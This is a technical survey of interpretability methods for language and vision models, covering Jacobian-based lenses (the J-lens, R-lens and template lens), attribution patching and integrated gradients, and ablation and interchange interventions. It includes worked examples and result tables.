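Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used S to measure how different two images look to people. They took DINOv2-S, an image encoder trained without human ratings, and recorded a 384-coordinate activation for each small image patch after the first of the encoder's 12 blocks. They averaged J′J for the map from these activations to the encoder's final output and kept the top 64 eigenvectors, which held 76.5% of the total squared sensitivity. The main part of their distance is the root-mean-square difference between two images' patch activations within this subspace.

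Backward passes can estimate J′J without computing the full Jacobian. If r is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one backward pass gives J′r. Because the average of rr′ is the identity, the average of (J′r)(J′r)′ is J′J. With 100 unlabelled images, the calculation took 35 seconds on one GPU.

The table shows how well distances based on different directions agreed with human ratings, averaged over four datasets.

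| Directions used | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| All 384 | 0.772 |
| 64 random directions | 0.772 |
| 64 principal components | 0.851 |
| 64 most sensitive directions | 0.905 |

One photograph shows where the gain comes from. JPEG compression and colour noise caused almost the same pixel error, but viewers rated the compressed version much worse (1.66, against 4.47 for the noisy one). The sensitive subspace contained 14.3% of the squared change in activations caused by JPEG compression, but only 6.4% of the change caused by the noise.

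This is good evidence for sensitivity over variance, with a few qualifications. PCA did best with 16 directions, and its best score on the development data was 0.883, compared with 0.913 for the sensitive directions. Saini and colleagues also used human ratings to choose among 245 configurations, though not to find the directions. Sensitivity was better for selecting directions than for weighting them, since giving all 64 directions equal weight worked better than weighting them by sensitivity, with average correlations of 0.916 and 0.897 on two datasets.

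The result also depended on the choice of output. Two lenses fitted on fresh image crops had an average squared cosine of 0.96. Measuring sensitivity at the next block instead of the final output reduced this to 0.51, compared with 0.17 for random subspaces.

### The J-lens

The methods described so far return unlabeled directions. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

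Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h(final, t′) be the residual stream at the final layer and position t′. For each layer, the J-lens uses a single matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers all source positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's pretraining data. The unembedding matrix W_U converts the final residual stream into logits. The product W_U J_ℓ has one row per token, and these rows are the J-lens vectors. If u is a token's row in W_U, the token's J-lens vector is v = J_ℓᵀu.

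If we ignore the normalisation just before the logits, v is the average gradient of the token's logit at the current and later positions. Among pushes of equal length, one along v therefore raises the token's average logit fastest. Later positions have a large share in the average, because a 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t and only 128 of them pair a position with itself. The J-lens averages the Jacobians without squaring them first, so opposite effects in different contexts cancel, whereas in S they add up.

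To read an activation, Gurnee and colleagues multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's final normalisation and W_U, and list the tokens with the highest scores. Ignoring the normalisation, a token's score is v′h. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an active J-lens pattern as a word on the model's mind. A high score means only that the activation has a large component along a direction that, on average, makes the word more likely.

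The definition is somewhat flexible. In most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. They found broadly similar results when they used only the current position, used only later positions, or held the attention patterns fixed.

Leaving the final normalisation out of J_ℓ saves a lot of computation. *An exploration of the j lens* explains that Gemma-4-31B has about 5,000 coordinates in its residual stream but about 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a Jacobian to the logits would be far larger. But the normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and some of Gemma's gains are about 30 times smaller than others. An SVD of the averaged Jacobian without these gains gave a few apparently dominant directions that had little effect when used for steering. The ranking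 of directions therefore depends on the units of the output as well as those of the activation. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses J-lens vectors to pass information between language models, includes the gains by multiplying them into u first.

J-lens vectors do work as steering vectors in other models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens vector about halfway through the layers made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. The other model, Qwen3-8B, reached only 52% at that depth but 98.7% at a later layer. The vectors are built to raise the chosen word, so their effect on other words is a harder test. The linear theory predicts that adding one word's vector changes another word's logit in proportion to the inner product of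 the two vectors. These predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes in log-probability, compared with 0.01–0.04 when the words were shuffled.

### Comparison with the logit lens

The logit lens is an older and simpler method, which *U-Space* (2026) credits to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist. It applies W_U directly to an intermediate activation, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, so a token's logit-lens vector is u.

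Suppose the Jacobian J_ℓ has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and tokens A and B have unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens scores A at 1 and B at 0. The J-lens scores A at 3 and B at 4, because the later layers convert much of the first coordinate into the second. The top-scoring token therefore differs between the two lenses.

Because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, the Jacobian across a few layers is often close to the identity, so the logit lens is a reasonable approximation near the output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens and the Jacobian-based lens had nearly perpendicular vectors for the same token in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The cosine similarity between these vectors rose to around 0.7 a little past the middle and approached 1 at the end.

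The J-lens and the logit lens were compared on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before giving its colour, red. The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but showed only word fragments in the earlier layers. The J-lens recovered the intermediate concepts more reliably on all six sets, by a modest margin on two and a substantial one on the other four. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction, measured by KL divergence.

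The ranking reverses when the lenses are judged by how well they predict the model's next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens through most of the network, and the tuned lens, whose map is trained on the model's own predictions, did best. Gurnee and colleagues do not count this against the J-lens, because they want to find intermediate steps, not the final answer. They still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

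### The J-space

A language model has more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its residual stream, so the J-lens vectors can span the entire stream. If they do, every activation can be written as a linear combination of them, usually in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to activations that are linear combinations of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients.

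For a fixed choice of k vectors, all such sums form a cone with its tip at the origin. The J-space is the union of these cones over every possible choice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ choices.

A union of cones is not a linear subspace. For example, if tokens A, B and C have the J-lens vectors (3, 0), (4, 5) and (−2, 1), the J-space for k = 1 consists of three rays from the origin. A linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its members, but the sum of the vectors for A and B, (7, 5), lies on none of these rays. For k = 2, the J-space is a wedge covering 153° of the plane. It still excludes (0, −1), although that point is a linear combination of the three vectors with some negative coefficients.

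The J-space grows with k, and can include every activation as k approaches the number of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and typically keep it at 25 or below. They arrived at 25 by rebuilding activations with more and more J-lens vectors until an extra one helped less than an extra random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors at that point was about 25. They also used smaller values, such as 16 for splitting concept vectors and 10 for some ablations. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) includes the limit of 25 in its definition of the J-space, which makes a convenient setting look like a property of the model.

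The J-space component of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it in Euclidean distance, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. The J-space component typically accounts for less than a tenth of the activation's variance. Because there are too many cones to check (10¹⁰⁰), the nearest point is approximated with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. Rescaling the coordinates changes Euclidean distances, so it can change which J-lens vectors the algorithm selects.

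J-spaces are not linear subspaces, so principal angles cannot compare them. Gurnee and colleagues propose measuring the distance from each activation in a dataset to each of two J-spaces, then taking the root-mean-square difference between the two distances. By this measure, two J-spaces can be close even if they have no vectors in common. The formula in their appendix uses the full linear span of each set of k vectors, which would allow negative coefficients, but the accompanying text specifies cones.

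### Concepts without a token of their own

The main limitation Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is that only single tokens have J-lens vectors. "Prompt injection" appears in a readout as two separate words, and "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". Some abstract concepts may be spread over many tokens and hard to recognise, even if the model represents them with a single direction. Longer phrases are difficult partly because their probability depends on the model having already produced their first tokens, so there is no single logit whose gradient one could average.

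Their first extension, the template lens, gives vectors to about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude writes short passages that the word would naturally continue, and the researchers average the activations at the end of these passages. If μ_w is this average and μ is the average over the other words, the vector for the word is

t_w = (C + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that stabilises the inverse. This is Fisher's discriminant again, with the total covariance C in place of the within-class covariance, so the extension replaces a measure of sensitivity with a probe.

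Gurnee and colleagues justify the substitution with Stein's lemma. If the activations x are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C, and g(x) is a smooth function such as the probability of the next word, then

average gradient of g = C⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is an average slope, as in the J-lens, and the right side is essentially the template vector. So under these assumptions, sensitivity and decoding give the same direction. But real activations are not Gaussian, and the next word depends on more than the activation at one position, so the match is only approximate.

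On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens recovered fewer intermediate concepts as their names grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. However, the template lens sometimes listed the final answer in early layers where the J-lens found the intermediate steps. Some words also appeared near the top of many readouts where they weren't relevant, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary.

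A second extension, the oracle lens, trains one model to generate short phrases for an activation, so it does not need a list of words in advance. Another trained model converts each phrase into an approximate template vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when a nonnegative combination of these vectors closely reconstructs the activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling by the covariance. On an email from a blackmail scenario, where the J-lens found "black", the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". The oracle lens takes much more compute than the J-lens because it requires training two extra models.

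Neither extension restores the relations between concepts. A J-lens readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model has connected the number to the animal. Some readouts also make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. They don't know whether these cases come from noise in the averaging, from concepts without single-token names, or from real content that people fail to recognise.

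## Importance as contribution: attribution methods

A direction with a steep slope matters little if the activation hardly moves along it, as with h3 in the four-coordinate example. Attribution methods multiply the slope by an observed change in the activation, usually the difference between its values on two inputs. The product estimates how much that change contributed to the difference between the outputs.

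Like the earlier score for natural changes, an attribution combines slope with movement, but it is computed for one pair of inputs rather than averaged over many. A coordinate that rarely varies can therefore receive a large attribution if it differs between those two inputs. Attributions also have a sign, so the contributions of two components can cancel.

### Slope times change

Let a be a component's activation on one input and a + δ its activation on another. M is a number that we compute from the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If we patch the component, inserting a + δ while the model processes the first input, M changes by

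Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A Taylor expansion around a gives

Δ = g′δ + ½ δ′Hδ + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient of M at a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only g′δ, which dominates when δ is small. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, credit the method to a 2023 post by Neel Nanda. It is appealing because it is faster than exact patching, which needs a separate forward pass for every component. Attribution patching computes g′δ for all components with two forward passes and one backward pass.

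The product g′δ, unlike the slope alone, has the same value after any invertible linear change of coordinates, because the changes in g and δ cancel.

The division of g′δ among directions depends on which set of directions we use. Suppose g = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 1), so the total is 1. If we divide it between the two coordinate axes, the first axis receives all the credit. If we divide it between the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first diagonal receives all of it, although it lies 45° from the first axis. An attribution can therefore rank directions only within a set chosen by other means.

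### Saturation and integrated gradients

The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Suppose M = σ(a) and patching moves a from 8 to 0. M falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, a true effect of −0.50. But the slope at 8 is only 0.000335, so multiplying the slope by the change in a gives an estimate of −0.003. If patching instead moves a from 0 to 8, the slope at the start is 0.25 and the estimate is 2, four times the true effect.

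Adding the second-order term ½ δ′Hδ improves the estimate only to −0.013, because the curvature at a = 8 is also nearly zero.

Integrated gradients uses slopes from the whole path between the two activations:

attribution of coordinate i = δᵢ × average of ∂M/∂aᵢ along the line from a to a + δ

In the sigmoid example, the slopes at 7, 5, 3 and 1 average 0.0623. Multiplying by −8 gives −0.499, very close to the true effect. With enough steps, the attributions of all coordinates add up to exactly M(a + δ) − M(a).

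This accuracy requires the user to choose a baseline (the starting activation) and a path. For example, if M = ab and both a and b move from 0 to 1 along a straight line, each receives half the credit. If a moves first, M stays at 0 until b moves, so b receives all the credit. The same happens with a baseline of a = 1 and b = 0, because only b moves. A straight line is a natural choice because it remains straight under any linear change of coordinates, but it may pass through activations that the model never produces.

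### How well the estimates match real patching

Early tests gave mixed results. According to Zhang and Wang, Kramár and colleagues identified two failures in 2024: gradients taken in the wrong region of a function, and positive and negative contributions that cancel. *RelP* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching and real patching for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, which process each position separately. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of mistakes with balanced parentheses, used real patching because circuits found with gradient estimates did not reproduce the model's behaviour well enough. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) instead used a variant of attribution patching with integrated gradients.

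More recent results suggest that the reliability of attribution patching depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from images and instructions. Attribution patching correlated with real patching at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and at 0.089 in π0.5.

Zhang and Wang provide the broadest comparison, covering 14 model-task pairs. They average the error over the five components with the largest true effects and report it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The one-step correction in the table adds ½ δ′Hδ. The five-step correction splits the patch into five smaller moves and applies the second-order formula to each. In the name task, the model must choose which of two names in a sentence should complete it.

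| Error (%) | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The one-step correction doubled the error in Pythia, where the patches were too large for a quadratic approximation. The errors on facts are harder to explain. For a single patched component, integrated gradients must approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Yet their error in Gemma stays above 40%, almost the same as that of the five-step correction. Either both methods miss a sharp jump along the path, or the calculation and the reference patch differ in some other way, so curvature alone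 may not explain these errors.

Much of the curvature arises in later layers, not at the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

Such errors can change which components a study reports. One attention head in GPT-2, known for detecting repeated tokens, ranks 7th by its true effect on the name task. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, and the one-step correction moves it up to 12th. But this correction takes one forward and two backward passes per head, while patching the head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The analysis is therefore more useful for explaining the errors than for replacing direct patching.

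*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses real patches to correct attribution patching. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, the errors of many components had the same sign. A component's error also tended to recur on other prompts, so averaging over a large dataset does not remove it.

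Zhang and colleagues patch a small representative sample of components, take the median error of the estimates for that sample, and add it to the estimates for the components they have not measured. They use the remaining time to patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 real patches per layer, this reduced the average error by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The sample must be representative, because the average error rose in eight of nine settings when they used the median error of the components with the largest estimates instead.

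They also used errors measured on earlier prompts to correct estimates of the average effect over many prompts. This cut the error by 75–79% for factual questions but raised it by 52% for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. Estimates from one task and model therefore need to be checked again on another.

### Freezing part of the calculation

Another approach changes the slopes. Many language models use the function SiLU(x) = x σ(x). At x = −2 its value is −0.238 and its slope is −0.091, so slope times x gives +0.182, which has the wrong sign. If we instead hold σ(x) fixed at its current value, 0.119, and differentiate only the remaining x, the slope becomes 0.119, and multiplying it by x gives exactly −0.238.

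But the frozen slope no longer predicts the effect of a small change in x. Raising x from −2 to −1.9 lowers SiLU(x) by 0.009, whereas the frozen slope predicts a rise of 0.012. Freezing therefore accounts exactly for the current value but does not accurately measure sensitivity.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies this idea to entire models. Golden freezes the attention weights, the denominators in normalisation, and the nonlinear factors in the activation functions, then computes a "detached" Jacobian with one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) and adding the results reproduces the model's final activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian gives a much larger error. Golden tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and an earlier version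 of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, included a compressed model with 70 billion.

The detached Jacobian is exact only at the input for which it was computed, so even a nearby input needs a new one. At each input, a few singular vectors account for most of the calculation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading input directions resemble tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the leading output directions resemble "most" and "first".

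Exact reconstruction does not make these directions unique. For the product ab, the frozen slopes (b, 0), (0, a) and (b/2, a/2) all have dot product ab with the input (a, b). The same ambiguity arises in the many MLP layers that multiply two branches. Golden freezes the nonlinear branch, which assigns all the credit to the other one. Freezing the attention weights similarly ignores any direction that only determines where a head attends.

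*RelP* uses frozen slopes in attribution patching, following rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method. In the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation between attribution patching and real patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

The R-lens applies three of these rules to the J-lens, the averaged Jacobian that assigns a direction to each token. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes the changes:

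- The backward pass treats the normalisation denominators in the residual stream as constants.
- It freezes the nonlinear factor in each activation function.
- Where an MLP layer multiplies two branches, it gives each branch half the credit. The ordinary gradient of ab is (b, a), which would count the product twice.

The R-lens is not a fully detached Jacobian, because attention keeps its ordinary gradients. The forward pass does not change, so both lenses read the same activations and any difference between their readouts comes from the measure. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that, under a condition on the rank of the maps, a single matrix at each layer converts every J-lens vector into its R-lens counterpart.

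The differences are large in early layers. On the token "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens lists "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens lists it at layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens never places it in the top 1,000. Across five sets of prompts, the R-lens found the expected intermediate concepts more often in all but the smallest models, and its advantage grew with model size.

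These readouts alone do not show that the model is already answering the question at layer 2, because "sushi" and "Japan" are closely associated anyway. An ablation on 30 multi-step questions gives better evidence. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The only exceptions were two smaller models when the researchers restricted the ablation to the first half of the layers.

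### Choosing the output to explain

An attribution also depends on M. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep the Jacobian fixed and vary only the output. They score each input token t by the length of v′Jₜ, where Jₜ is the Jacobian from the token's embedding to the final activation and v is a direction in that activation. They use three choices of v:

- Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of one chosen token, so it measures influence on that token's logit.
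- Fisher Scope uses the direction along which a small push changes the whole next-token distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final activation itself. Lengthening this activation scales up all the logits, which makes the model more confident.

Fisher Scope needs this indirect definition because multiplying slope by change doesn't work for KL divergence. Before any change, the divergence from the original distribution is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every input would receive an attribution of zero.

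The scopes differ most when there are several good next tokens. When Llama 3.2 translates a difficult phrase from Dante, many wordings are plausible. Semantic Scope would explain only one of them, while Fisher Scope links the whole distribution to the relevant Italian phrase. When the model continues a series of numbers, its predictions form a bell curve over about 20 values. Semantic Scope with the target "84" highlights only the inputs that raise that token's logit, while Temperature Scope highlights those that affect the width of the curve.

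Liu and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros. The table shows the average fall in the log-probability of the correct token, on the last words of stories and on German-to-English translation. A larger fall means a better ranking.

| | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | Semantic | Fisher | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
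| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B, stories | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 1.17 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

Across six models and both tasks, a scope significantly beat the older methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. The winner was always Fisher or Temperature Scope, even though the test measures the probability of the correct token and neither scope uses that token.

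All three scopes measure sensitivity, since none multiplies the slope by a change. Semantic Scope and input × gradient have the same target, and each did better in six of the 12 comparisons, so multiplying by the input brought no consistent benefit. This is not a fair test of attribution patching, because the input × gradient baseline takes the length of the vector of products, which discards their signs, whereas attribution patching sums the signed products.

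Integrated gradients clearly outperformed the other methods only on translation in Gemma-3 4B, and that advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros. They think its weaker results elsewhere come partly from the path it integrates along. Near the zero baseline, the interpolated inputs trigger attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

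### The local interaction basis

Attribution needs a set of directions to score. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to derive such a set from both variance and gradients. They first applied PCA, dropped directions with almost no variance, and rescaled the rest to a variance of 1. They then collected the Jacobians to the next layer over many inputs and used the right singular vectors as the new directions. In the general formula, M is S and R is the inverse of C, so this method uses the score for natural changes, with the next layer as the output.

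They use integrated gradients with a baseline of zero to measure how strongly a direction in one layer affects a direction in the next. They argue that this is the only method that has all of a set of desirable properties, including attributions that add up to the total and stay consistent under changes of coordinates. In practice, they usually replace the integral with the slope at its endpoint, which is exact for some activation functions and approximate for others.

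The method worked fairly well on small networks. In five transformers trained on modular addition, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant directions under PCA and only 3 in the new basis. In an image classifier, a single direction in the last layer separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the full model, while PCA spread the distinction over several directions.

In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions encoded position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. PCA gave very similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method did not achieve its aim in language models. They suspect it failed because it assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If they are right, even a unit-independent measure that combines variance and sensitivity cannot recover the features as long as it returns at most one direction per dimension.

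### From attribution to learned importance

Several of the same researchers then turned from activations to weights. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components, with the goal of explaining each output using as few of them as possible. The first version, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used gradient attributions to decide which components were active on an input. The method was sensitive to its training settings, and the paper gives the attributions as one possible cause. They approximate the effect of an ablation only to first order and become unreliable when an attention softmax saturates, as in the sigmoid example. The paper suggests integrated gradients or learned masks as alternatives.

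*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) took the second approach. It trains a function to predict how far each component can be ablated on a given input, from 0 (completely) to 1 (not at all). Training applies random partial ablations within the predicted limits and penalises changes in the output. With this penalty alone, the function could assign 1 to every component and ablate nothing, so a second penalty pushes the values towards 0.

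*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a full language model with 67 million parameters. Each component has the form uv′, so it reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. Ablating a component with importance 0, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged, while ablating one with importance 1 changes it. The paper also replaced random ablations with ones chosen to change the output most, because a decomposition that holds under random ablations may still fail under a particular combination.

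Testing components in combination matters when they can replace one another. Suppose the output is the larger of a and b, and both equal 1. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Testing each separately would suggest that neither matters, while testing them together shows that they can't both have an importance of 0.

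## Importance as the effect of an intervention

Researchers check attributions against real patching, but patching and other interventions are also importance measures in their own right.

Unlike a probe, an intervention tests whether the network uses a direction. *PLOT* (2026) applies a strict version of this test: a network contains an algorithm's variable only if changing part of the network has an effect that matches the effect of changing the variable in the algorithm. A decodable direction can fail the test. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes a probe that read a variable from a small transformer almost perfectly, although steering along the probe's directions had virtually no effect on the output.

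However, an intervention shows the effect of only one change, and the experimenter decides, often without noticing, how large that change is.

### Interchange, ablation and steering

Most interventions replace v′h, the activation's coordinate along a direction v, with some value c and leave everything perpendicular to v alone:

h_new = h + (c − v′h)v

They differ in the choice of c:

- Interchange uses the coordinate from a second input, c = v′h_source.
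- Zero ablation uses c = 0.
- Mean ablation uses the average coordinate over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses the coordinate from a randomly drawn input.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least, on average over a dataset.

Steering adds a fixed amount, h_new = h + αv, so the change to h has the same length for every direction. With the other methods, this length is |c − v′h|, which depends on the data.

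In the four-coordinate example, zero and mean ablation agree because every coordinate averages zero. Suppose instead that h3 averages 1, with the same standard deviation of 0.01, and that the next layer subtracts the extra 1:

y = h2 + 20(h3 − 1) + 50 max(0, h4 − 2)

Every input still produces the same output. The table shows the root-mean-square change in y, rounded.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
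| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Mean or optimal ablation | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | 0 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Steering by 10 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 400 |

Zero ablation ranks h3 first because it moves h3 by a hundred standard deviations. Mean ablation moves h3 by only one standard deviation, so h2 ranks first. Resampling has a larger effect than mean ablation because the old and new values both deviate from the mean, but it gives the same ranking as mean ablation.

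An interchange between random inputs has the same typical effect as resampling, but researchers usually pick pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect. If h3 is the only coordinate that differs between the two inputs, it ranks first, as it does with attributions.

### Distributed alignment search

An interchange can test a direction, but someone has to propose the direction first. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by gradient descent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it with a task about four objects, w, x, y and z. The right answer is "true" if both pairs (w, x and y, z) match or neither does. DAS then works as follows:

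1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, here V = "w equals x". The algorithm compares V with whether y equals z.
2. The algorithm supplies a target answer for a pair of inputs. Take the base input (A, A, B, C), for which the answer is "false", and the source input (D, E, F, F), in which the first pair doesn't match. If V takes its value from the source, neither pair in the base counts as matching, so the target is "true".
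3. An orthogonal matrix rotates the activations of both inputs. The first k rotated coordinates of the base take the source's values, the others stay as they are, and the inverse rotation turns the result back into an activation. If the k swapped directions are the columns of Q, then h_new = h_base + QQ′(h_source − h_base).
4. The network processes this activation. The training loss is the cross-entropy between its output and the target, which is small if the network gives the target a high probability. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed.

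The score is the interchange accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's answer matches the target.

The rotation allows DAS to find variables that no single neuron holds. In a small example by Geiger and colleagues, a network computes "p and q" from two neurons, which contain the two inputs rotated by 20°. It answers "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. The neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) for p = 0, q = 1 and (0.60, 1.28) for p = q = 1. Suppose we want to copy p from the second input into the first. Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is wrongly "false". Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer is correctly "true".

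On the task with four objects, DAS reached an accuracy of 100% in the first layer of a trained network when it aligned the variables for both pairs. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%. Both accuracies are the best of three runs, measured on training pairs.

Even perfect accuracy may not show which variable a subspace stores. In the older language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that behaved exactly like the relation "this word entails that word". But a second rotation split it into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. The subspace for "w equals x" did not split this way.

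DAS is also flexible enough that it achieved better-than-chance accuracy in a network with random weights, once the hidden layer was far wider than the input. It can still fail in a large model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used DAS to look for the carried digit in addition. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping them produced the predicted answer for only 1 of 64 held-out pairs in one model and 8 of 64 in another. This could mean that the model doesn't use the variable, or that DAS searched in the wrong place.

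The researcher must choose the layer, the token position and, in the original method, k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made k learnable. However, *PLOT* points out that finding the right layer and position may still require fitting DAS at many of them.

Researchers can also set k to 1. Emneby and colleagues trained a single direction in Llama-2-7B so that swapping it between two people would transfer their decade of birth. The typical error fell from 3.7 decades without the swap to 2.5 with it, so this direction controls only part of the answer.

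DAS also depends on the units of the activation, because each swap preserves everything perpendicular to the chosen subspace.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is an arbitrary value for most components, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Most published comparisons of replacement values remove whole neurons, attention heads or layers, but the same issue arises for a single direction.

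*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the units most involved in grammatical judgements from seven language models. In five of them, whose average activations are close to zero, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often differ from zero, as h3's does in the modified example.

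The most important components often stay the same when the type of intervention changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for word problems, and accuracy fell by 41 points with zero ablation and 36 with mean ablation. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small ranked first for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and interchange.

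The choice of replacement value matters more when researchers test whether a few components are sufficient by keeping them and replacing all the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested the same components both by removing them and by keeping only them. The removal results agreed to within seven points across zero, mean and resampled values. When only those components were kept, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values.

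Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation to settle the choice of replacement value. They argue that an ablation can harm performance both by deleting information about the input and by distorting later computation, for example when the replacement value makes one input look like another. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, since none of their replacement values depends on the input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm, and a random replacement can do no better on average than the best constant. Any extra harm from the other methods must therefore come from distorting later computation.

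One study measured how removing each head and MLP layer from GPT-2 Small affected its performance on the name task. For comparison, it also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on the same prompt with different names.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |
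| Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this method's effect (median) | 11% | 33% | 18% | 100% |

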